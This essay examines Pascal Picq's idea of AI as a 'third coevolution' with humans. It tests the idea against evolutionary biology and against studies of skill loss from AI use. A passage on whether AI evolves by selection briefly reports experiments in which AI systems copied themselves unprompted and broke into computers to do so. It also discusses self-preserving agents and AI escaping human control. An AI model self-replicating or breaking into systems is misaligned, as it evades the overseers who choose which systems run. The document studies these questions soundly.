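# Pascal Picq's view of AI as human-machine coevolution

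## Who Pascal Picq is and which evolutionary ideas he uses

Pascal Picq (born 1954) is a French paleoanthropologist, a scientist who studies human evolution, largely through fossils. Since about 2017 he has argued in books, interviews and lectures that artificial intelligence (AI) is part of human evolution. He says people have always evolved alongside other species and alongside their own tools, and are now beginning to evolve alongside machines that learn. Biologists call this kind of mutual change coevolution, and much of what Picq says about AI depends on how broadly that word can be applied.

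### Career

Picq studied theoretical physics and prehistoric archaeology in parallel at two Paris universities, then wrote a thesis in paleontology, according to *Pascal PICQ*, a profile on the French prehistory site Hominidés. He then did postdoctoral work at Duke University Medical Center in the United States, where he stayed as a research associate and instructor in anatomy. He studied the skulls of hominids, the family that includes humans, their ancestors and the great apes. He used experiments to work out the functions of skull features and how natural and sexual selection had shaped them.

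From 1991 Picq was a *maître de conférences*, or lecturer, at the Collège de France, the Paris institution whose professors give public courses. Herder's *Pascal Picq*, a publisher's author note, says he took part in research there but did no teaching, because the assembly of professors had not elected him to a chair. English pages often give him a higher rank. PCA-STREAM's *Pascal Picq* calls him a professor, and *Who will take power?*, from his own publisher, Odile Jacob, says he held the chair of paleoanthropology and prehistory. Yves Coppens held that chair from 1983 to 2005, and in *Paléoanthropologie et préhistoire* he describes the 2004–2005 course as the last of his regular teaching. Picq has since left the Collège, and Cairn.info's *Pascal Picq*, an author page on a French journal platform, lists him as a former researcher at both Duke and the Collège.

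Picq also spends much of his time with companies. Speakers Academy, an agency that offers him for talks, links him to a French association for managers and several business circles, and mentions his columns for the financial daily *Les Echos*. His 2011 book *Un paléoanthropologue dans l'entreprise* ("A paleoanthropologist in business") applied evolutionary thinking to innovation and running groups. His work with companies probably explains why "innovation", "ecosystem" and "adaptation" appear so often in his writing on AI, where he uses them as both business and biological terms.

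Picq can be careless when he writes about subjects other than fossils and apes. In the 2017 book, he introduces Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher, as an American biologist at Harvard. *M. Picq fait de la prospective* quotes the passage. It is a scathing review published in September 2017 by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble group that campaigns against industrial technology. Picq's books exist mainly in French, and this review is one of the easier places to read his own sentences because it quotes him at length with page numbers, though a group hostile to him chose the quotations.

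### The works that bear on AI

*Qui va prendre le pouvoir ?* ("Who will take power?") came out on 10 May 2017. Odile Jacob's English synopsis describes a history of progress in seven periods, which is hard to reconcile with reviewers' accounts of the book. Pièces et main d'œuvre describe three parts: profiles of a dozen monkeys and apes, a study of political scheming among chimpanzees, and a final part on robots. A friendlier review in Revue Politique et Parlementaire gives much the same description. Picq argues that people must learn to understand the minds of apes before they can live well with artificial ones, and that robots will gain power only if people passively hand it to them.

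A year later he turned to transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan. *Le nouvel âge de l'humanité* ("The new age of humanity") is written as a conversation with a high-school student. Allary published it on 24 May 2018, according to SIDE's book-trade entry, *Le Nouvel âge de l'humanité*. In the book, Picq presents digital technology as the start of a new age, following the Paleolithic, the Neolithic, the ages of metal and the industrial revolutions. The phrase "a third coevolution" already appears in the English synopsis, 2 Seas Agency's *The New Age For Humanity*.

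The book most directly about AI, *L'Intelligence artificielle et les chimpanzés du futur*, followed in early 2019. Its title borrows a jibe at people who refuse to join with machines. À contretemps' *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, another hostile review, traces the jibe to the British cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick. Picq calls for "an anthropology of intelligence" in the subtitle, and argues that humans should work out how to live with several kinds of intelligence at once, animal and artificial. He summarised this thesis in English that June in Dassault Systèmes' *Are machines, like animals, governed by the laws of evolution?* (2019), an interview from the French software company's annual report.

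*Sapiens face à sapiens*, also from 2019, is mostly a history of the human species, with AI as one part of a "digital revolution" that coincides with mass urbanisation and a damaged planet. Picq argues that the more a species succeeds, the more it has to adapt to the consequences of its success.

The last item is a lecture at Nantes, *L'IA et le nouvel âge des intelligences* ("AI and the new age of intelligences"). The university does not date the recording, but it describes Picq as a former researcher at the Collège de France. Notices from 2019 still list him there, so the lecture is probably later than all four books. Picq describes the human brain as above all a social brain, made for exchange with other minds, and asks what happens to it when people submit to networks and to algorithms that compete for their attention.

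He seems not to have written another book on AI since 2019. Odile Jacob's list of his titles, *Pascal Picq*, continues with works on women and evolution, and The Art Newspaper's *Modernité de l'art pariétal* (2022) reviewed his book on prehistoric art. The Hominidés bibliography runs to 2023 and lists no later book on AI, but it is incomplete and omits even the 2019 one.

### The claim that runs through them

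Picq's works together argue that humans have never evolved alone. They coevolved first with the organisms around and inside them, then with their own techniques, and a third coevolution, with digital technology, is now starting. Picq told Dassault Systèmes that the threat "will not come from the machines but from how we interact with them". He warns that if machines take over physical and mental effort, people will decline into dependence, which he calls the Planet of the Apes syndrome. His remedy is to adapt deliberately, keep human ways of thinking diverse, and take other intelligences seriously, beginning with those of animals.

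That last demand comes from ethology, the scientific study of animal behaviour. Picq points out that some fifty years ago researchers studied animal intelligence without asking what went on inside the animal's brain, and he sees people now approaching AI in a similar way. In the 2017 book he also says that a society unable to understand chimpanzees will be helpless before the machines it builds. That inference is weaker than he makes it look. Chimpanzees and humans had a common ancestor six or seven million years ago and inherited most of their brain anatomy from it, so insight into one species tells us something about the other. Chimpanzees and computer programs have no common ancestor, so although studying apes may usefully break people's habit of treating human intelligence as the only kind, that doesn't mean it will explain how an AI system works.

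Picq also gives two different accounts of how new the present moment is. In a signed passage that Odile Jacob prints with the 2017 synopsis, he compares today's technologies with the stone tools and fire that changed the first humans, and says the mechanisms are the same and only the scope and speed differ. Yet the summary of the 2018 book describes a rupture that humanity may not survive. Both could be true, since an old mechanism can have a new and terrible result. But a reader would draw different conclusions from the two passages about whether the past is a good guide to AI.

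### Natural selection, and why it has no goal

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common. It happens when individuals differ, their offspring inherit those differences, and the differences affect how many offspring survive. No individual has to intend the change. In the soot-darkened woods of industrial England, for example, birds spotted pale peppered moths more easily than dark ones, so dark moths left more offspring and became the common form.

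Natural selection is slow in humans. If carriers of a genetic variant leave 5% more children than everyone else, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. A variant that starts in 1% of the population then needs about 94 generations to reach half of it, which for people means well over two thousand years. AI has therefore not had time since 2017 to substantially change human genes this way. People have changed what they know and habitually do, so Picq's claim about the present can be true only if "evolution" includes those changes too.

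Mutations, the copying errors that supply new variants, arise without regard to what an organism needs, and selection then depends on which organisms reproduce under current conditions. Evolution has no set direction toward complexity either. Fish that live in dark caves, for example, have repeatedly lost their eyes. In a 2001 radio interview reproduced in the Hominidés profile, Picq said that evolution did not proceed by successive grades and that living apes are neither more nor less evolved than people, having evolved for just as long. But his publisher's French summary of *Le nouvel âge de l'humanité* presents transhumanism as the culmination (*aboutissement*) of millions of years of evolution. On Picq's own account of biology, evolution has no culmination, and AI can't be a higher stage of it.

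### Adaptation, and why "adapted" does not mean "good"

In biology, an adaptation is a trait spread by natural selection, or the process that spreads it. The Arctic fox's white winter coat is an adaptation because foxes that were harder to see against the snow left more young. A trait can be an adaptation without being desirable, since the test is whether it helps animals leave more descendants in their environment. For example, male lions that take over a pride often kill its cubs, which brings the mothers back into heat sooner, and this behavior is plausibly an adaptation. Some adaptations even harm the population in which they spread. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects a person against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease. The gene persists in malarial regions because the protection offsets the harm.

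A trait can also outlast the conditions that favoured it. In a 2016 interview that Pièces et main d'œuvre quote, Picq says that people rely on past adaptations, and that what made them successful may not be enough in a world they have since changed.

In his social writing, though, "adapt" usually means to change habits or institutions deliberately. A company can choose to adapt in this sense and do it within a year, whereas a population of moths adapts without choosing, mostly through some moths leaving fewer young than others. When Picq writes that humans must adapt to a digital world, he is giving advice that biology can't justify, because even if a way of life would spread under given conditions, those conditions may not be worth accepting.

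### Coevolution and its relatives

In coevolution, two or more lineages each change the selection acting on the others. For example, some newts in western North America carry a nerve poison. Garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to it, and this resistance in turn selects for more poisonous newts. A species that adapts to another without altering it in return has not coevolved with it.

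Picq uses the word "coevolution" in an unusual way. When two species depend on each other and change together, as orchids and the butterflies that feed from them do, he calls it co-adaptation. He keeps "coevolution" for a chain or network in which one species does a service for a second, which does one for a third, so that a change anywhere affects the whole ecosystem. Most biologists would call the orchid and its pollinator a textbook case of coevolution, and the network diffuse coevolution. His distinction is harmless as long as the reader knows about it, but it makes the word easier to apply to AI. In a large network almost everything influences almost everything else, so it is easy to overlook the demanding part of the definition, which is selection in both directions.

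In gene-culture coevolution, cultural practices change which genes are favoured, and genes in turn affect culture. Where people kept cattle and drank milk, adults who could digest it left more children, and as such adults became common, dairying became more worthwhile. This is established science, and it is the strongest support for Picq's view that humans are shaped by their own inventions. Jean-Jacques Hublin, who now holds the chair of paleoanthropology, takes a similar view of the whole field. The Collège de France sums up the argument of his opening lecture as "the constant interaction between the biological and the cultural".

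Niche construction is the process by which organisms change their surroundings and thereby the selection acting on them and their descendants. When beavers dam a stream, for example, the pond favours traits suited to still water in the beavers born there. Picq does not use the term in the Dassault Systèmes interview or in the passages that Pièces et main d'œuvre quote from his 2017 book. On page 312 of the book, he writes that new traits arise without a plan but, if selected, change the environment. He makes this point while comparing the inventor to variation and the entrepreneur to selection, following the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

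"Niche construction" is a fair label for that remark, though not Picq's own. The remark covers only half of the idea, that novelties change the environment, and leaves out how the changed environment then affects those who live in it. The other half appears in the thesis of *Sapiens face à sapiens* and in Speakers Academy's account of his research, where human societies "invent techniques that force them to adapt". This feedback is still looser than the beaver's, because a dam changes which beavers reproduce, whereas a new technique can force a society to reorganise within a decade without changing who has children.

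## Three coevolutions: microbes, tools and intelligent machines

Picq summarized his scheme in the 2019 interview with Dassault Systèmes as three coevolutions that accumulate without replacing one another. The oldest covers "interactions between all the organisms". His example is the human microbiota, the microbes that live in and on the body, with which he says people are still coevolving. The second is unique to humans. Techniques and customs have changed how people eat, produce and trade, and he adds that human bodies and minds can change very quickly too. He described the third, which brings in digital technology, as "on the verge of" happening. Two years earlier, in a line that Pièces et main d'œuvre quote, he had written that a new phase of human evolution had just begun, so he is vague about when the third starts.

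Picq illustrates the third stage with veterinary science rather than a robot or a chatbot. One Health joins human and animal medicine to catch diseases that could cause pandemics, and Picq expects its convergence with new technologies to bring about the third coevolution. This stage therefore involves people, machines and other species together. The example could include real selection, because culling and vaccination change which strains of a virus spread. But Picq talks only about better knowledge and changed relationships, and those can improve a great deal without anything evolving.

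### The quarrel with transhumanism

Picq presents the third coevolution as a rival to transhumanism. He says transhumanists believe that human lifespan, health and mental ability peaked in the late twentieth century, so people now need technological additions to go further. He doubts that this will happen, and expects technology to transform how people relate to ecosystems and what they know about other species. In the description of his Nantes lecture, he likewise says we should rethink how humans became human by starting from exchanges between different minds, including non-human ones.

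Picq could make a better objection from evolutionary biology, which is that evolution has no culmination, so a species has no peak to reach. But this applies only to the premise he attributes to transhumanists, that humans have peaked. They hardly need that premise, since someone can want to live to 150 whether or not human lifespans have stopped rising.

Elsewhere Picq sounds much closer to the people he argues against. The 2 Seas Agency synopsis of his 2018 book describes transhumanism as already carrying humanity into a new age, which it calls the "third coevolution". The agency wrote the synopsis to sell the book, so it may overstate his view. But in a sentence from his 2017 book, quoted by Pièces et main d'œuvre, Picq himself writes that our only chance is "augmented intelligence". He therefore seems to object to making the upgrading of individual bodies the goal of human development,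 but he has no general objection to people using machines to think better.

### Orchids, moths and gut bacteria

Whether any of the three stages deserves the name depends on what counts as coevolution, and Picq sets one of the best examples aside. In 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a spur about 30 centimetres long. He predicted that a moth with a tongue to match must exist, and naturalists described one in 1903. The usual explanation runs in both directions. A moth with a longer tongue reaches more nectar. An orchid with a longer spur makes the moth push its head against the flower, where pollen sticks to it. Each therefore favours greater length in the other. (The English text of the interview has "pollen tubes" getting longer. A pollen tube is the thread that a pollen grain grows to reach the egg cell, so Picq presumably meant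 nectar spurs.)

The microbiologist Mazel (2025), in *Les humains ont-ils coévolué avec le microbiote intestinal ?*, uses the strict definition of coevolution, in which each partner exerts selection on the other. The orchid and the moth fit this definition exactly. Picq calls such pairs "co-adaptation" and adds the condition that if one partner disappeared, the other would too. Biologists don't require this, and many pollinators visit more than one kind of flower.

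Picq's "coevolution", a chain in which each species does the next a service, leaves out the condition that selection be reciprocal. A change can travel a long way down a chain without ever altering selection on the species where it started. Talk of "services" also draws attention away from predators and parasites, although arms races like the one between newts and garter snakes are among the best-documented cases of coevolution. A coevolutionary relationship can be bad for one or both sides, including when one side is a machine.

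Gut bacteria, Picq's own example of the first stage, do not easily fit the strict definition of coevolution. They certainly evolve. By Mazel's cautious estimate, about 100 million new mutations arise every day in the bacteria of a single human gut. Diet can steer this evolution. When researchers kept one bacterial species in mice on ordinary feed, it gathered mutations that probably helped it digest fibre, while in mice on a sugary Western diet it gathered mutations linked to digesting the mucus that mice produce. When the researchers put evolved and ancestral bacteria into the same mice, the evolved bacteria outcompeted the ancestral ones.

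There is little evidence of influence in the other direction, from bacteria to human genes. Bacteria move between hosts too freely to stay tied to one human lineage. Comparisons among great apes suggest that at least about 75% of the bacteria studied passed between primate species over the last few million years. Some gut bacteria in Japan and elsewhere in Asia have acquired genes for digesting seaweed from microbes that live on it, and Mazel thinks this hints that microbial evolution could have helped people adapt. But he concludes that nobody has shown coevolution between humans and their gut bacteria, whereas Picq stated it as a fact. Malaria would have been a better example for Picq. The parasite made the sickle-cell gene advantageous, and some strains of the parasite now carry variants that partly overcome the gene's protection.

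### Milk, and how slowly genes change

Dairying, the standard case of gene-culture coevolution, is a much better example of the second coevolution. Young mammals make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, and most stop making it after weaning. In Europe, East Africa and Arabia, different mutations allow adults to keep making lactase, and these mutations spread after people started milking animals. Farmers meanwhile bred their cattle for milk, so people and cattle also changed each other, which meets even the strict definition of coevolution.

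How long does such a change take? The earlier figure of about 94 generations, for a variant whose carriers leave 5% more children, comes from a simple model of the odds, meaning the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers. (Estimates of the real advantage from milk digestion vary widely, and 5% falls inside the range.) For the variant to go from 1% of people to half, its odds must rise from 1/99 to 1, a 99-fold increase. The number of generations *n* must therefore satisfy

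1.05ⁿ = 99, so *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94.

At 25 years a generation, that is roughly 2,400 years, and going from 50% to 99% takes just as long. In the first 25 years, the variant rises from 1% to about 1.05%. Even if carriers had twice as many children as others, an enormous advantage, the variant would take more than 160 years to reach half the population. The model ignores chance and the details of inheritance, but neither would plausibly shorten the time to a few decades.

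Any human response to AI within decades must therefore be cultural or developmental. With milk, too, culture often changed faster than genes. Few Mongolian herders carry the variants for digesting milk as adults, yet they live largely on dairy food, partly because they ferment it and the microbes use up much of the sugar. Developmental change happens when people with similar genes grow up differently in different surroundings. European men became roughly ten centimetres taller in the century or so before 1980, mainly because children ate better and fell ill less.

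Picq's remark that humans are "a very malleable species" fits changes of this sort. Growing up with AI could well affect how people remember, write or pay attention. But a developmental change can vanish in one generation if the surroundings change back, and a society can drop a habit even faster. Anyone who groups these changes with the spread of milk digestion should say so, because the timescales differ by a factor of a hundred.

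### Do AI models evolve by selection?

Machines might still be evolving even if human genes are barely changing. In a passage of the 2017 book that Pièces et main d'œuvre quote, Picq lists chatbots, robots that work beside people and objects connected to one another, and concludes that we are now in a "Darwinian digital space" that increasingly escapes our control. In the interview he added that part of AI was moving towards "artificial Darwinism".

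French engineers already used that phrase for evolutionary algorithms, which literally perform selection: a program generates many candidate designs, scores them, and copies the best with small random changes. But developers make chatbots mainly by taking one large network and gradually adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. This process needs no competing networks or offspring. If selection shapes these systems, it does so mostly outside training, when people decide which models to keep, copy and build on.

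The biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differing rates of spread) can be used to test whether AI evolves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI meets all three, since many developers build many systems and competition determines which features become common. Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, gives a more detailed argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI agents differ in their algorithms and data, new versions build on old ones, and agents that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves tend to replace the rest. Hendrycks applies the same conditions to languages and legal systems, which shows that they are easy to meet. If AI evolves only in the sense that contract law does, Picq's view is correct but not very informative.

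On Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to use, anyone can copy an existing model, vary it by training it further and publish the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among the 1.86 million models there and found that related models have similar traits. This is decent evidence of inheritance, but the study took the traits from the models' metadata and descriptions, so a developer who copied a parent model's description along with its weights would add to the resemblance. When a company trains a new model from scratch, it doesn't copy weights from the old one. Any inheritance comes through the data, code and experience that its engineers carry over.

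The selection of AI models is mostly deliberate. Developers drop models that score badly or cost too much to run, and customers switch to a competitor. Developers also train models on users' ratings. Unlike mutation, the variation is deliberate too, since engineers retrain a model to fix a particular fault.

For this reason, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals in *The Selfish Machine?* They draw on the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. A process that satisfies the minimal conditions becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more from above. Foresight Institute's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a notice for a talk by Boudry, gives the breeding of friendly, obedient dogs as the model.

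Domestication is a better comparison than the mutualism of orchids and moths. Orchids and moths reproduce by themselves, and neither plans the other's future, whereas a breeder controls which animals have young. Selection can also have results that breeders don't want. People who chose pugs for their flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, and developers who select models for users' approval can end up with models that flatter. But dogs can breed without anyone's permission, while today's models depend on people to reproduce them. In that respect, models are more like the seedless banana, which spreads across the world because growers keep planting pieces of it.

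The biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, think this comfort may not last. They separate "breeding", which people control, from an "ecosystem" in which AI systems copy themselves and vary without control. They think breeding can already go wrong, because developers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems broke into computers to do so. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but the abilities remove an obstacle to such an ecosystem. If the copies survived, varied and spread with nobody choosing among them, the banana comparison would fail, and Picq's phrase about a Darwinian space escaping our control would become literally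 true.

In *Why AI is not about to go feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepts that Darwinian selection works in computers as well as in living things. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. So the two sides agree about what would be dangerous and disagree mainly about how near it is.

### When a product becomes a partner

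AI also differs from the moth and the gut bacterium in that humans made it. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) when something that arises within a lineage can become a Darwinian individual, a member of a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. This usually doesn't happen. Tools and languages, for example, have reshaped human evolution but still depend on the people who use them.

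Transmissible cancers show that part of an organism can become a lineage that evolves on its own. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils began as cells in one animal's body. They now pass from one devil to another, accumulate mutations and undergo selection.

Today's large language models do not meet this standard. Rainey calls their condition "persistence without descent". Companies retrain and update them, and each version keeps improvements made to the last. This resembles the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed before Darwin. Rainey's phrase fits a commercial service that one company updates better than it fits the open models on Hugging Face, which have something like descendants. But a person made each of these descendants, or set up the software that did, so they still lack the independent reproduction that Rainey finds missing.

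Such systems can nevertheless change the conditions under which people live and have children, and therefore how natural selection acts on people. Rainey also describes two ways the relationship could go further. First, AI systems might start reproducing on their own and form partnerships with people, as once-separate microbes did when they merged into the first complex cells. Second, children might inherit AI from their parents. If institutions ensured that every child received a system derived from the ones its parents had used, each pairing of person and AI would have parents and offspring, and selection could favour some pairings over others. Families already hand down devices and accounts, but this is far from a reliable rule of inheritance.

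Rainey's earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes changes in how information is stored and passed on from changes that also create a new unit of selection. Picq's third coevolution looks like a change in how information is passed on, and nothing he says in the interview requires a new unit, which may be fortunate. When complex cells formed, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they created AI. Picq hopes that people will coevolve "intelligently" with machines, but coevolution does not guarantee that people will end up in charge.

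### How literally to take the third coevolution

The third coevolution has not happened in the strict sense, because AI has had no time to change human genes noticeably and AI models don't reproduce independently. The One Health example is a loose metaphor, since Picq identifies no selection in it. A more defensible claim, between these two, is that people copy both human habits and AI systems, and that each affects which versions of the other get copied. Coevolution is then a useful analogy, as long as one remembers that people do most of the choosing on both sides. Picq's critics complain that evolutionary language hides this human choice.

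Picq is not alone in using "coevolution" broadly. *Becoming human in the age of AI*, a 2026 paper on cognition, applies the term to the way people's thinking and their uses of AI change together. The engineer Edward Ashford Lee goes further. According to the bookseller Stämpfli's description of his book *The Coevolution*, Lee thinks it may be more defensible to see technology as a product of Darwinian coevolution than of intelligent design from above. That view is hard to reconcile with the amount of deliberate design in each AI model, though Lee could reply that nobody designs the direction of the whole industry.

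The analogy would be more useful if it led to testable predictions. For example, if AI coding tools work best in programming languages with a lot of published code, programmers have a reason to choose those languages and publish more code in them, which gives later models more to train on. Researchers could compare programmers who got the tools early with similar ones who got them late, then check whether later models improved most in the languages whose use had grown. If both groups chose the same languages, or if the models' improvement did not track the new code, there would be no coevolution in this case. A claim about human genes would be much harder to test, because researchers would have to show that AI affects how many children people have, that the effect depends on inherited traits, and that those traits then become more or less common over generations.

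Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether an AI system has the parts of an evolutionary loop. They would ask whether it can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in them, and whether rewriting or retraining produces variants. They would also check for pressures that favour some variants, such as benchmarks or market success, and for access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computers or robots. Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records. If those records showed variants spreading without any developer or customer having chosen them, Picq would have the evidence he now lacks for his Darwinian digital space.

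## The warning that people will decline by depending on machines

Picq's main warning about AI is that people will decline by depending on machines. The warning would hold even if no machine ever evolved. He calls this decline the Planet of the Apes syndrome, after Pierre Boulle's 1963 novel *La Planète des singes*. In his 2017 book he also describes a modern form of it, the "syndrome of the planet of the robots".

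### Boulle's novel as Picq reads it

In Boulle's story, a journalist lands on a planet where apes govern and do science while humans live as speechless animals. He later learns that humans once ruled there and kept apes as servants. A summary in the newspaper *Le Monde*, which Pièces et main d'œuvre quote, gives the clearest step-by-step account of Picq's reading. In this account, machines produce everything people need, and trained apes provide all the services. Humans stop exerting themselves because they don't have to, eventually lose the ability to do so, and end up enslaved.

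A journalist wrote that summary, but it fits what Picq writes himself. In a passage that Revue Politique et Parlementaire quotes, he says that we will enslave ourselves if AI makes life so easy that we stop being physically and mentally active. He compares this to "voluntary servitude", the idea of the sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie that a tyrant rules only because his subjects keep obeying.

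The novel can also be read as a story without decline. In *La Planète des singes de Pierre Boulle (1963)*, Viguier (2021) takes it to be about what would have happened if apes had evolved into *Sapiens* and humans had not. Pièces et main d'œuvre add that the theme of people softened by abundance goes back to Greek and Roman historians. So the story shows that the fear is old, but it isn't evidence that the fear is justified.

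Picq's moral leaves out the apes' own part in Boulle's plot. They learn to speak, refuse orders and drive their masters from their homes. Human laziness gives them the opportunity to take over, but they also have to want to. Picq sees this difference, since he expects people to hand their power to robots without a fight.

Picq's remedy is augmented intelligence. On page 239 of the 2017 book, he reverses IA, the French abbreviation for artificial intelligence, to get AI, for *l'intelligence augmentée*. The term usually means that people keep thinking for themselves, with a machine's help. But the same chatbot can explain a proof to a student or write it out for her, so whether it augments her intelligence depends on how she uses it.

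The warning combines the claim that heavy reliance on AI weakens human abilities with the claim that machines are not themselves a source of danger. Either claim could be true without the other.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The most direct evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using such a tool on some days in late 2021. Before the tool was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In roughly the first three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

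This is a steep fall for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But lost skill may not explain all of it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed to the doctors' extra workload in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025). The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more people from the waiting list.

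Two details in the results also call for caution. Most of the fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. When the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the rate from before they had the tool. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients could have lowered the second-period rates both with and without AI.

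A Norwegian trial, which shares an author with the Polish study, found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors it was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced ones it was 31.9%, then 39.5%, then 36.3%. Neither group's rate without AI changed significantly.

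The experienced doctors' figures make a fall as steep as the one in the Polish study unlikely, though the two studies counted different growths. The other group's result is less certain because three of its doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest an explanation that would reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off. If so, the Polish doctors' problem was more inattention, from being used to AI's help, than lost skill. Inattention is much easier to reverse, though the difference doesn't matter to a patient whose adenoma goes unnoticed.

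In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right to me for colonoscopy.

### Essays, fractions and unfamiliar topics

The study that drew the most attention is weaker evidence of decline than its title suggests. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Signals from different parts of the scalp were least closely linked in the ChatGPT group. In the first session, 83% of that group could not quote a line from the essay they had just written, according to Slashdot's *MIT Experiment Finds ChatGPT-Assisted Writing Weakens Student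 Brain Connectivity and Memory*. But people have little reason to remember sentences a chatbot wrote for them, and using the brain less during an easier task doesn't mean losing any ability.

Only the fourth session tested what happened when people lost the tool. It had 18 participants, some giving up ChatGPT and others trying it for the first time. Those giving it up showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands. In *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants. They also note that people who had used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as those who had used no tool, which counts against the idea that relying on any outside tool builds up a "cognitive debt".

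Larger experiments give Picq better support. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, some participants could ask an AI assistant for help with 12 fraction problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout, and they skipped problems more often.

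The first experiment tried to exclude people who couldn't do fractions, but weak participants in the AI group got through by using the assistant's answers. When Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so the remaining gap probably comes from missed practice or less willingness to try. The second possibility is close to what Picq means by laziness, although participants were paid the same whatever they answered and might have tried harder with something at stake.

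Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken afterwards without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

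How people used the AI may explain much of the disagreement. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Contractor and Reyes likewise separate "augmentation", where students work with AI, from "automation", where it does the work. Students who automated handed in better essays, but this advantage was gone a week later. However, probably only about seven students automated. People in both studies also chose how to use AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with.

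A school experiment avoids part of that problem by varying the tool. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse alone than students who practised without one, while a tutor designed to guide students largely prevented the harm. This supports Picq's preference for augmented intelligence but counts against the idea that using machines automatically causes decline.

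All these effects appeared within minutes or weeks, but Picq is talking about lifetimes. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises the longest-term evidence relevant to his claim, an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them and did worse on later supervised tests of what they remembered. People may also fail to notice such a loss. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they would do without it.

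### When losing a skill matters

Losing some skills does little harm. Few people can still navigate by the stars, but most never need to. Picq can hardly object to all delegation, since elsewhere in the 2017 book he calls a society that leaves work to robots a "reasonable utopia".

Delegation can also save lives. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez describes, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. If the tool is always available and always performs this well, how accurately a radiologist reads scans alone matters less than how accurately the radiologist reads them with the tool.

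People need the unaided skill when the tool fails, and may need it to notice the failure. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI system gave wrong suggestions or missed a cancer. Software engineers face the same problem when they check AI-written code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which engineers who learned a new programming library with AI did not finish significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later quiz.

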